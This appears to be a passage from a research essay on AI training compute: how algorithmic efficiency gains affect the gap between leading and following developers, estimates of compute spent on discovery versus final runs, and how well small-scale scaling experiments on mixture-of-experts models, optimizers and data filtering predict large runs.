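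Their curves are only conceptual, so they don't show by how much. The power law from the first section gives an answer for one kind of improvement. Suppose that two developers each spend their entire budget on the new method, one with 10^23 FLOP and the other with 10^25. Because the gain rises as they reach lower losses, the follower matches an old-method run of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP and the leader matches one of 2.4 × 10^26. Measured in old-method compute, the gap between them has grown from 100x to about 316x. In general, a gap of R becomes

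R^(α′/α)

where α is the old method's exponent and α′ the new one's. If the exponents are equal, copying leaves the gap exactly as it was. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and Transformers, a tenfold gap becomes about 24x and a hundredfold gap nearly 600x, though those exponents come from very small models.

The change is less dramatic than these multiples suggest. In the invented example, the leader's loss above the floor is 31 percent lower than the follower's when both use the old method and 37 percent lower when both use the new one. The new method also improves the follower's own model.

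The follower does best if it aims to match the leader's last model. With the new method, anyone with 8 × 10^23 FLOP can match what used to take 10^25, the full 12.6x saving. So a competitor may well be able to replicate a leader's results with a fraction of the original compute, as Denain and Wu suggest, while falling further behind the leader's next model. A follower with 10^23 FLOP can't match even the last model, since it has only an eighth of the compute needed.

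Pilz and colleagues also consider what happens when their assumptions fail. If a task has a ceiling above which better models are no more useful, followers catch up with the leader. If leaders increase their spending faster than followers, the gap widens. Leaders may also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then leading developers' methods were spreading mainly through staff who changed jobs. Released parameters help followers, because they provide a model that a follower could not have trained even with the most efficient methods it could achieve.

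### Epoch AI's reply

*Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. Copying would help them catch up only if it benefited them more than the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that it benefits them much more, because leaders copy too. Leaders read the academic literature and can study openly released models, and researchers move in both directions between laboratories with more compute and those with less.

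The point is stronger for scale-dependent methods. A follower that discovers and publishes one uses its own compute on the search, but leaders benefit more because their runs are larger.

Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a closed model's methods on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train a new one, while the leader continued to improve. Epoch AI notes that this leaves out the time needed to find out what works. It also notes that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from the leaders has not removed the need to spend on experiments. That inference is fair, but the figures don't show what the experiments were for. On Cohen and Levinthal's account, some could have been needed for copying, and others could have been attempts at original methods.

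As a rough guide to the size of these effects, Epoch AI cites an economics paper in which a 10 percent increase in research by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 percent. If the same relationship held for a tenfold increase, which is far outside what the result was meant for, the company's value would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI admits that the figure isn't directly comparable. Market value depends on profits as well as knowledge, and a company can learn a great deal from a rival without earning more from it.

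Overall, it concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, but it calls the evidence limited. It is more optimistic about followers that train on text generated by the leaders' models, and guesses that such training narrows the gap severalfold without closing it.

Most of this reply concerns whether a follower can catch up with the leaders. Leaders' copying and their continued progress during the follower's training run both affect that, but neither makes it more expensive to reproduce an existing model. Spending on experiments does, because it counts directly in the copier's ratio. If followers have to repeat much of the discovery work, copying is expensive even when the model they are copying doesn't change.

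## How much compute discovery has taken

A copier can't save more than the first developer spent on discovery, so the amount matters to both sides of the dispute. Researchers have estimated it in two ways, with results that differ by a factor of about a thousand. The first method adds up the experiments in the papers that introduced each efficiency gain. For 36 methods used in leading open models, those experiments would cost a few million dollars at recent prices. The second takes a company's total spending on R&D compute and subtracts its final training runs, which for OpenAI in 2024 leaves around $4.5 billion.

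### Adding up the published experiments

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, both open-weight models from 2024. He included a method only if the developers had built it into these models or their predecessors, or had cited it as the inspiration for something they built. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP needed to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations. Where the paper gave enough detail, he also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips.

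The experiments in the Transformer paper come to 4 × 10^19 FLOP, all run on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat them in a little over a day. Some of the other entries are far larger.

| Innovation | Year | Published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splitting text into tokens) | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
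| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 1 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Grouped-query attention (a milder form of multi-query attention) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| FP8-LM (training with 8-bit numbers) | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Half of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP each. All 36 together took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the eleven that used the most compute account for 98 percent of that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4o, so the published experiments took 3 to 15 percent as much compute as that model. They would cost about $3.4 million on chips that rent for $2 an hour and run at a quarter of their peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

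Nine of the innovations, a quarter of the list, took negligible compute. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so the inventors didn't have to train a model to check whether quality suffered. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for spreading a training run over many chips has a negligible FLOP count, but its developers tested it on a cluster with the combined peak speed of about 480 H100s. A laboratory with eight chips could not have run that test, even though it could have performed the same number of operations.

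Barnett found that a researcher limited to either the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight H100s could still have done the published experiments for about half the list. He thinks this overstates how much such limits would slow research, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully.

Excluding the negligible entries, Barnett finds that the experimental FLOP per innovation grew 2.53x a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x). Computation per dollar improved by about 1.3x a year, so researchers also spent more money per innovation. If the trend continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP.

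That growth could mean that the easy discoveries are gone and new ones need larger experiments. It could also mean that researchers used more compute because they had more. Barnett finds that the FLOP used in a paper rises with the hardware available, and he thinks this explains at least part of the trend. An experiment can also use much more compute than it needs. Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what its inventors used, although they already knew what to look for.

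### What the papers leave out

Barnett's totals omit most failed experiments, because researchers rarely publish them. They also omit the earlier work that each paper built on and most of the later work that tested its method in larger models. For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Barnett's figure for the experiments that produced the Chinchilla scaling laws is less than a fifth of that, so it can't include this larger run, which confirmed them.

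In two cases, Barnett lists DeepSeek's own test of a borrowed method as a separate entry, and one of those tests used more compute than the original experiments.

Barnett's list omits methods that closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep secret. If those are also the methods that need the largest experiments, the list is biased toward discoveries that took little compute. Barnett also didn't estimate how much compute each innovation saves, so his data can't show whether the most valuable methods took the most compute to find. Gundlach and colleagues attribute nearly all the scale-dependent gain to the Transformer and Chinchilla. On Barnett's list, the Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer experiments, but the Transformer produced a much larger gain.

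Failed experiments alone are unlikely to explain why company spending is so much higher. If researchers used ten times as much compute on unpublished attempts as on published experiments, the list would cost about $37 million, still less than 1 percent of what OpenAI spent in a year.

### Subtracting final runs from company spending

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Of the two Chinese developers, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, each over twelve months ending in 2025.

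The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published when listing on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less reliable because Epoch AI derived it from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when spending for the last quarter of the year was still a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Final runs would be about 8 percent of the total if OpenAI had used three years, and 12 percent if the $1 billion was the full cost.

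None of the companies reports what its final runs cost. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu estimate the FLOP for each released model and convert it to dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. They assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, the version of the H100 made for China, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.2 million at the highest utilization and lowest price, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilization and highest price. To get error bars, they draw 50,000 random combinations of these values and recalculate the total each time. They count models released a quarter after the spending, since developers pay for training before release.

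Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used for GPT-4.5, the largest model in OpenAI's total, than about its FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at the same $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, so this model alone could account for 3 to 24 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The real uncertainty is smaller, because all three values are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the 9.6 percent figure is still much less precise than it looks.

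MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute the company hasn't disclosed. Denain and Wu guess that training it cost $18 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million. That is more than half of the roughly $32 million total for MiniMax's final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves Hailuo's experiments in the total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the R&D compute, final runs would be about 18 percent of the rest.

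The spending totals also have problems. In a separate breakdown of company expenses, Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months plus the quarter before, so at least one of the figures is wrong. If the nine-month figure is correct, MiniMax spent more than they assume and its final-run share is lower than they estimate. Epoch AI also lists $183 million for Z.ai in the first half of 2025, which is 85 percent of its twelve-month total. With spending rising that fast, some of the money may have gone to models released too late for Denain and Wu to count, in which case their estimate of Z.ai's share is too low. But Z.ai's total covers only the computing services it buys from others. If it also did R&D on its own hardware, that would make the true share lower.

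Even if spending figures are accurate, shares of spending can differ from shares of computation, because companies also pay for chips that sit idle between experiments or while someone works out why a job failed. Engineers work hard to avoid idle time in a final run. If OpenAI's other R&D achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6 percent of the spending but 17.5 percent of the FLOP. Under the same assumption, MiniMax's final runs would account for 22.6 percent of the spending but 37 percent of the FLOP.

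Later filings have added larger totals but no breakdown of this kind. The main one is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from it that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Internal use includes staff using Claude for their own work, so the figure covers more than R&D compute as Denain and Wu define it. Anthropic treats its chips as a single pool and doesn't separate final runs from experiments. OpenAI has also filed to go public, but confidentially.

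Anthropic's filings give some idea of how reliable estimates based on press reports are. Epoch AI used such reports to estimate that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.1 billion for R&D. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion from the prospectus, so the estimate was about 7 percent too low. The estimate of OpenAI's total may be about as close, but nobody outside the company can check how much of that total went to final runs.

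### The same final run at three companies

If followers save on discovery by copying, final runs should make up a larger share of their spending. One way to compare the three companies is to assume each paid for an identical $500 million final run and divided the rest of its budget as Denain and Wu estimate.

| Company | Final runs as share of R&D compute spending | Implied R&D compute bill | Spent on everything else |
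|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $5.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| MiniMax without Hailuo | 12.2% | $4.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $4.1 billion | $3.6 billion |

On these figures, MiniMax would get the same final run for less than half of OpenAI's total bill, but they don't establish that copying accounts for the $3 billion difference. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax fits the prediction, and they cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's, as is MiniMax's when Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies with wide error bars are not strong evidence either way.

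More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because a company's final-run share can change for reasons unrelated to copying. Suppose a company trains two models for $20 million each and releases one. The released model's $20 million counts as final-run spending, and the other $20 million counts as R&D. If the company releases both, its final-run share doubles, although it has done the same experiments. The share also depends on what else a company is researching. OpenAI's $5 billion paid for work on images, video and reasoning, and probably for models released after the period Epoch AI examined. A company with fewer projects would have a higher share even if it invented every method it used.

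The comparison also assumes that discovery spending grows in proportion to the cost of the final run. MiniMax's final runs cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody knows whether preparing for a $500 million run would take fifteen times as many experiments, or experiments fifteen times as large. MiniMax might need to spend only slightly more on discovery than it does now if small experiments predict large runs well, but much more if they don't.

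Measuring how much compute copying saves would require comparing a developer that found a method with one that copied it for a similar model, using records of what each experiment was for. None of the three companies has published such records.

### Ai2's records of its own experiments

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that develops open language models, has come closest to reporting discovery compute. It has published its development compute for two generations of models, based on its own logs.

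*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers Ai2's OLMo models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Before the final runs, Ai2 did 813 development runs to make training more stable and to choose settings and a data mixture. These runs took 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41 percent. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and final training used 913, so development accounted for 33 percent of the total. The final-training figure includes six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as R&D would raise development's share of electricity to 40 percent.

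About 70 percent of the energy used in development went to models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the same sizes as the main models that Ai2 released. Most of these runs must have been short. The 375 development runs with 7-billion-parameter models used about half a megawatt-hour each on average, while the final run for OLMo 2 7B used 157 megawatt-hours, about 300 times as much. The ratio is nearly the same for the 13-billion-parameter models. A few runs could have been very long, but most of Ai2's experiments trained a full-sized model on a small amount of text, which takes much less compute than a run near the scale of the final one.

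*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development took 82 percent of the GPU-hours for Ai2's next generation, Olmo 3, which included models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The paper describes this as an increase from about 50 percent of total compute in the earlier project. But the earlier paper reported that development used about half as much energy as final training, or about a third of the total, so the increase was larger than the 2026 paper suggests.

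| Stage of Olmo 3 | Development (GPU-hours) | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.79 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixture | 2.42 million | 0.06 million | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.64 million | 0.14 million | 92% |
| All stages | 6.85 million | 1.49 million | 82.2% |

Mid-training is a shorter stage of continued training on carefully selected text. Ai2 used almost as many GPU-hours on experiments with mid-training and the data mixture as on all other pre-training experiments, although the final mid-training runs were tiny.

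Ai2's shares are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Ai2 counts GPU-hours for one family of models, while Denain and Wu count dollars for the whole company.

Ai2's records allow a more direct comparison with Barnett's list. Ai2 trained both Olmo 3 models on about 6 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula the final pre-training runs took about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the pre-training experiments kept the chips as busy as the final runs did, they took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as all the published experiments on Barnett's list combined. At half that utilization, they would have taken about as much as the experiments on the list.

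Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory, may have used as much compute preparing a single family of models as dozens of research teams reported using to introduce 36 innovations. Most of the earlier OLMo models had a standard Transformer design similar to Llama's, and Ai2 describes experiments largely on settings, stability and data. The two estimates of discovery compute are so far apart partly because Barnett counts each method once, when researchers introduce it, but every developer then has to fit it into its own recipe and repeat much of that work for the next generation of models.

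### What the rest of the money buys

Apart from final runs, only Ai2's records put separate numbers on any part of R&D compute.

Data generation is the easiest to identify. Ai2 produced synthetic data for Olmo 3 on a different supercomputer with different chips, so Morrison and colleagues leave it out of the 82 percent. Using energy use, they estimate its carbon emissions at 675 tonnes, about 17 percent of the operational total, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final runs and 2,757 for development. But Ai2 used this data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so generating it adds little to the compute used to find pre-training methods.

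The only measurement for unreleased models is the 84 megawatt-hours that Ai2 used on the six internal OLMo models, about 6 percent of that project's electricity. The figure could be much higher for a company that trains a large model and then decides not to sell it. Denain and Wu can't separate unreleased models or data generation from other R&D at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai.

Nobody has published how much compute went to search and how much to validation. Ai2 combines hyperparameter searches, failed runs, data experiments and ablations in one total for each stage. Even its detailed logs might not be enough to separate the two, because the same run can serve both purposes. For example, a 7-billion-parameter run that compares three data mixtures is both a search for the best mixture and a check that the rest of the recipe works at that size.

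For a copier, the split between search and validation matters most. Another developer could avoid nearly all of Ai2's 2.79 million GPU-hours of pre-training experiments if they were mostly search, but would have to repeat much of the work if they were mostly validation.

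## Whether small experiments predict gains at large scale

How much compute a developer needs for discovery depends on how well its small runs predict its large ones. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without extra chips. One objection is that finding new methods takes "near-frontier" experiments, such as runs that use 1 percent of a laboratory's compute, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can do only a fixed number of those. Davidson argues that small runs may predict large ones well enough to find new methods without near-frontier experiments.

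Davidson replies that researchers might be able to extrapolate from runs that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the lab's compute. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now do fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over that time, and he thinks it hasn't.

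This historical argument is weaker than it looks. A company's own budget matters more to it than the world's supply of chips. A company that raised its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million could still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size for half the cost of the model. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from a few old discoveries that saved more compute as training runs grew. In that case, the measured rate of progress could have stayed steady even if researchers were finding less.

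Josephson answers that even a "small" test at a leading laboratory is now large. Josephson and Davidson agree that extrapolation works from some fraction of the final run, but disagree about how small that fraction can be. If experiments need to be about 1/2,000 the size of the final run, as in the earlier example of two hundred H100s running for a week, only rich developers can test many ideas. Many more developers can do so if 1/100,000 is enough.

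### How a scaling ladder works

Researchers usually extrapolate from a scaling ladder, a series of training runs of increasing size. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether to use the new method from the invented example in a final run of 10^25 FLOP. It might start with runs of 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP. At each size it trains models with the old method and the new one, tries several learning rates and other settings for both, and keeps the best result for each. If it tunes only one method, it will overstate that method's advantage.

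Next, the laboratory fits one power law to the old method's best losses and another to the new method's, with the same floor, and uses the two curves to calculate the gain f(C) at 10^25 FLOP. In practice it would want more than three sizes, because three points barely constrain a curve. Finally, it trains a larger pair of models that were not used in the fit. In the example, the predicted gain at 10^22 FLOP is 3.2x. If the gain measured with the larger pair is close to that, the laboratory has some reason to trust the curve at larger scales.

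With ten tuning runs per method at each size, the ladder takes about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02 percent of the final run. The larger pair takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, nine times as much as the ladder. Testing a hundred candidate methods on such ladders would take about 1 percent of the final run's compute, while testing each with one run at 10^23 FLOP would take as much compute as the final run. If ladders work, search takes little compute, and validation accounts for most of the compute used in discovery.

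### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A laboratory can try ten learning rates at 10^18 FLOP, but at 10^25 FLOP it usually has enough compute for only one run. The best learning rate for a small model is often too high for a large one, so a good method can fail in the final run because its settings are wrong.

In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues published a technique for avoiding this, called muP (maximal update parametrization). It adjusts each layer's starting parameters and learning rate to suit its width, so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. The best learning rate then stays roughly constant as the model gets wider, so a developer can tune a narrow model and reuse its settings in a wide one. The theory concerns width, so developers still need experiments for other things that grow in a large run, such as the amount of text.

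Another approach is to extrapolate the settings too. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, did this for mixture-of-experts models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They searched for the best settings in runs of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and found that as compute (C) increased, the best learning rate fell as C^(−0.153), while the best batch size, the amount of text processed in each step, rose as C^0.364. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following these rules would halve the learning rate and make the batches about five times larger.

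To test the rules, the team fitted them to runs of up to 10^20 FLOP and predicted the best settings at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The predictions held for several mixture-of-experts designs, but the test used only three times the compute of the largest fitted runs. Ordinary models, which use every parameter for every token, followed different rules. A laboratory testing an unfamiliar method may therefore have to work out new rules for that method before making a fair comparison.

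Small models can also help with faults that appear in large runs. In 2023 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two kinds of instability known from large Transformers, one in the attention layers and one in the output layer, by training small models at higher learning rates. Remedies already used in large models worked in the small ones too. Developers can therefore study known instabilities with much less compute. But the team knew what to look for because other developers had already run into these problems in large runs, and a fault that nobody has seen is harder to provoke on purpose.

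### How errors grow with distance

Suppose that the ladder in the invented example measures the gain at 10^20 FLOP correctly, as 1.26x, but can only establish that the gain's exponent is 0.20 ± 0.05. The final run is five orders of magnitude larger, so the predicted gain lies between

1.26 × 10^(5 × 0.15) ≈ 7x

and

1.26 × 10^(5 × 0.25) ≈ 22x

The true value is 12.6x. An error of δ in the exponent, extrapolated over d orders of magnitude, multiplies or divides the prediction by 10^(d × δ). For the same error in the exponent, a longer ladder narrows the range, as the table shows.

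| Largest run in the ladder (FLOP) | Gain at that size | Predicted gain at 10^25 FLOP | One pair of runs at that size, as a share of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.3x | 7x to 22x | 0.002% |
| 10^22 | 3.2x | 9x to 18x | 0.2% |
| 10^23 | 5x | 10x to 16x | 2% |
| 10^24 | 7.9x | 11x to 14x | 20% |

A small error in measured loss can shift the estimated gain exponent by 0.05. The gain exponent is 1 − α/α′, which is 0.20 when α is 0.08 and α′ is 0.10. If the laboratory estimated α′ as 0.094 or 0.107 instead, it would get a gain exponent of 0.15 or 0.25. On a ladder from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, misjudging the new method's loss above the floor by about 3 percent at one end is enough to cause an error of that size. For a model with a loss of 3 and a floor of 1.7, 3 percent is about 0.04, and poor tuning can easily raise the loss by that much.

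Even so, a prediction of 7x to 22x is good enough for deciding whether to use the method. Extrapolation is least helpful for small gains, which are the most common. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies frequently find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. If a ladder ending at 10^20 FLOP shows a steady 1.2x gain, with the same uncertainty of 0.05 in the exponent, the gain at 10^25 could be anywhere from 0.7x to 2.1x, so the laboratory wouldn't know whether the method would help or do harm.

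This partly reverses the case for near-frontier experiments. If the curves keep their shape, the methods with the steepest gains are the easiest to identify from a series of small runs, and a laboratory needs large runs mainly to evaluate methods with modest gains. But the calculation doesn't test whether the curves keep their shape, and a good fit to small runs isn't enough to show that they will, since Kaplan's rule also fitted its small runs well.

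### Mixture-of-experts models

The best public test of ladders comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of the many sub-networks, or experts, in a layer. The activation ratio is the share of experts that each token uses, and granularity is how finely the layer is split into experts.

The earliest of the main studies (Clark and colleagues, 2022) got the direction of the trend wrong, concluding that mixture-of-experts models were more efficient than ordinary ones only up to a certain size. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) traces this conclusion to training every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models need more text to reach their best performance, so the larger ones were undertrained. Larger runs with the same amount of text would have repeated the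 mistake.

Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of text, training more than 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They fitted a curve relating loss to model size, amount of text and granularity. From the curve, they calculated that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP would match an ordinary Transformer trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the gain would exceed 40x beyond 10^25 FLOP. When they set aside the 20 percent of models with the best results and refitted the curve to the rest, it hardly changed. But the models they set aside were in the same size range as the rest. Since each token used only a small part of each model, even the largest runs probably took less than 10^20 FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude below the 10^25 FLOP behind the 40x figure.

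Tian and colleagues trained a larger model to test their prediction. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, using 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP for the main comparisons, and chose the settings for each compute budget with the rules described above. Their formula, fitted only to designs with gains below 6x, predicted the higher gains well. For a run of 10^22 FLOP with an activation ratio of 3.1 percent and a granularity of 12, it predicted a gain of more than 7x.

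The team then built a model close to this design, Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active. They trained it and an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model on the same trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, Ling-mini-beta took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, 17 times as much as the largest run behind the prediction, and the ordinary model took about 3.7 × 10^22. The two models finished within about 0.01 of each other in loss, although Ling-mini-beta used about a seventh of the compute.

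The extrapolation succeeded over a little more than one order of magnitude. However, the two models performed differently on some tasks despite their equal loss. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks, against 44.0 for the ordinary model, but it scored only 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The 7x figure would have misled a developer that cared most about such problems.

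The multipliers in the two studies look closer than they are, because one is for 10^20 FLOP and the other for 10^22. Tian and colleagues' formula gives the values below for the design they tested. (The calculation takes logarithms to base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity, which reproduces the 7x prediction.)

| | Krajewski and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at 10^20 FLOP | 20x | 4.6x |
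| Gain at 10^25 FLOP | over 40x | 14.5x |
| Growth of the gain with compute | about C^0.06 | about C^0.10 |
| Test on a larger model | none | 17.5 billion parameters, about 5 × 10^21 FLOP |

The studies disagree more about the size of the gain than about how fast it grows. At 10^20 FLOP, which is close to the data in both, their estimates differ by a factor of more than four. Tian and colleagues suggest several reasons, including different definitions of granularity. Krajewski and colleagues also used a sparser design, with an activation ratio of 1/64 instead of 1/32, and kept the same training settings at every scale. If Tian and colleagues' formula is right, the sparser design explains little of the difference, because changing the ratio raises the gain at 10^20 FLOP only from 4.6x to 5.5x. The fixed settings are therefore a more likely cause, though nobody has rerun the older experiments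 with better ones.

Both studies are evidence against the constant 2x gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for mixture-of-experts models. Academic groups and a company outside the very top tier established that the gain grows with scale, using runs that are tiny by the standards of leading laboratories. Those runs did not establish how large the gain is.

The best values for some of the finer design choices also changed with scale. Tian and colleagues found that the best share of experts to use for every token, rather than choose token by token, was 16.7 percent in runs of up to 10^20 FLOP but 8.3 percent in larger ones. The effect on efficiency was minor, but a laboratory that stopped testing at 10^20 FLOP would have picked the wrong value for larger runs.

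### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch's corrections into changes to the parameters. Most developers have used AdamW, a version of Adam. Researchers have proposed many replacements, some of which they say are at least twice as fast. Muon and SOAP, two of the best known, take account of how the parameters in a layer's matrix relate to one another, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately.

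*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 proposed optimizers and found speed-ups very different from those in the original papers. The advantage over AdamW also shrank as models grew. SOAP came fairly close to its claimed speed-up of 1.4x, reaching 1.2x to 1.3x in models of 300 and 520 million parameters. Claims for Muon varied much more, from 1.3x faster than AdamW in the public speed contest where it first attracted attention to 2x faster in experiments by the developers of Kimi, a Chinese model.

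The paper attributes much of that difference to how the comparisons were run. Kimi's developers used an unusually low learning rate for AdamW in models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which made Muon look better. In one comparison, they also stopped training before the learning rate had fallen to its final value. Other groups reported gains of 2x to 3x after training on less text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, where optimizers of this type may have a larger advantage. A ladder can't correct for such errors, because if AdamW is badly tuned at every size, the results may fall on a neat line and still show the wrong gain.

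Measuring whether an advantage shrinks as models grow is also hard. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), which proposes a variant of the SOAP optimizer that uses fewer computational resources, reports losses for three model sizes.

| | 124 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.370 | 3.040 | 2.847 |
| Muon | 3.313 | 2.998 | 2.806 |
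| SOAP | 3.305 | 2.983 | 2.791 |
| Muon's lead over AdamW | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| SOAP's lead over AdamW | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.056 |

Both leads shrink as the model grows, but so does the benefit of making the model larger. AdamW's loss fell by 0.330 between the first two sizes and by 0.193 between the last two, so matching a lead of 0.04 takes more extra compute in a large model than in a small one. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, Muon's lead corresponds to a compute saving of very roughly 1.4x at all three sizes. The margins of error, up to 0.012 on each loss, are too wide to show whether the saving grows or shrinks with model size.

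Much larger runs by Nvidia suggest that the advantage persists. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens, and both newer optimizers consistently beat AdamW. The small experiments had therefore correctly predicted which optimizers were better. But SOAP became unstable with large batches, and the team had to modify it to eliminate sudden jumps in the loss. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, AdamW's results got worse, while those of the two newer optimizers did not. Developers use large batches to keep many chips busy at once, so this benefit matters most in runs that a small laboratory would never do.

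### Data filtering

Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web, keeping only what their filters rate as good. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) against this practice. The paper describes a gain from filtering that shrinks as compute increases and eventually becomes a loss.

The three Stanford researchers made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The mildest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2.1 percent. They then trained models of increasing size on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured the loss on three separate collections of better-quality text.

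The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute and the best with enough compute. A model with 15 million parameters never did as well when trained on the unfiltered sample as on most of the filtered ones, even after 100 billion tokens. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, and larger models did so earlier. Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models, unlike small ones, can learn from bad text without it interfering with what they learn from good text.

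Deliberately bad text gave a similar result. Adding documents with their words in random order made the 15-million-parameter model worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually got better, except when the scrambled text was eight times as long as the original, and in that case its loss was still falling when training stopped. A laboratory that tested only the smaller model would have concluded that scrambled text is harmful and seen no sign that the effect might reverse.

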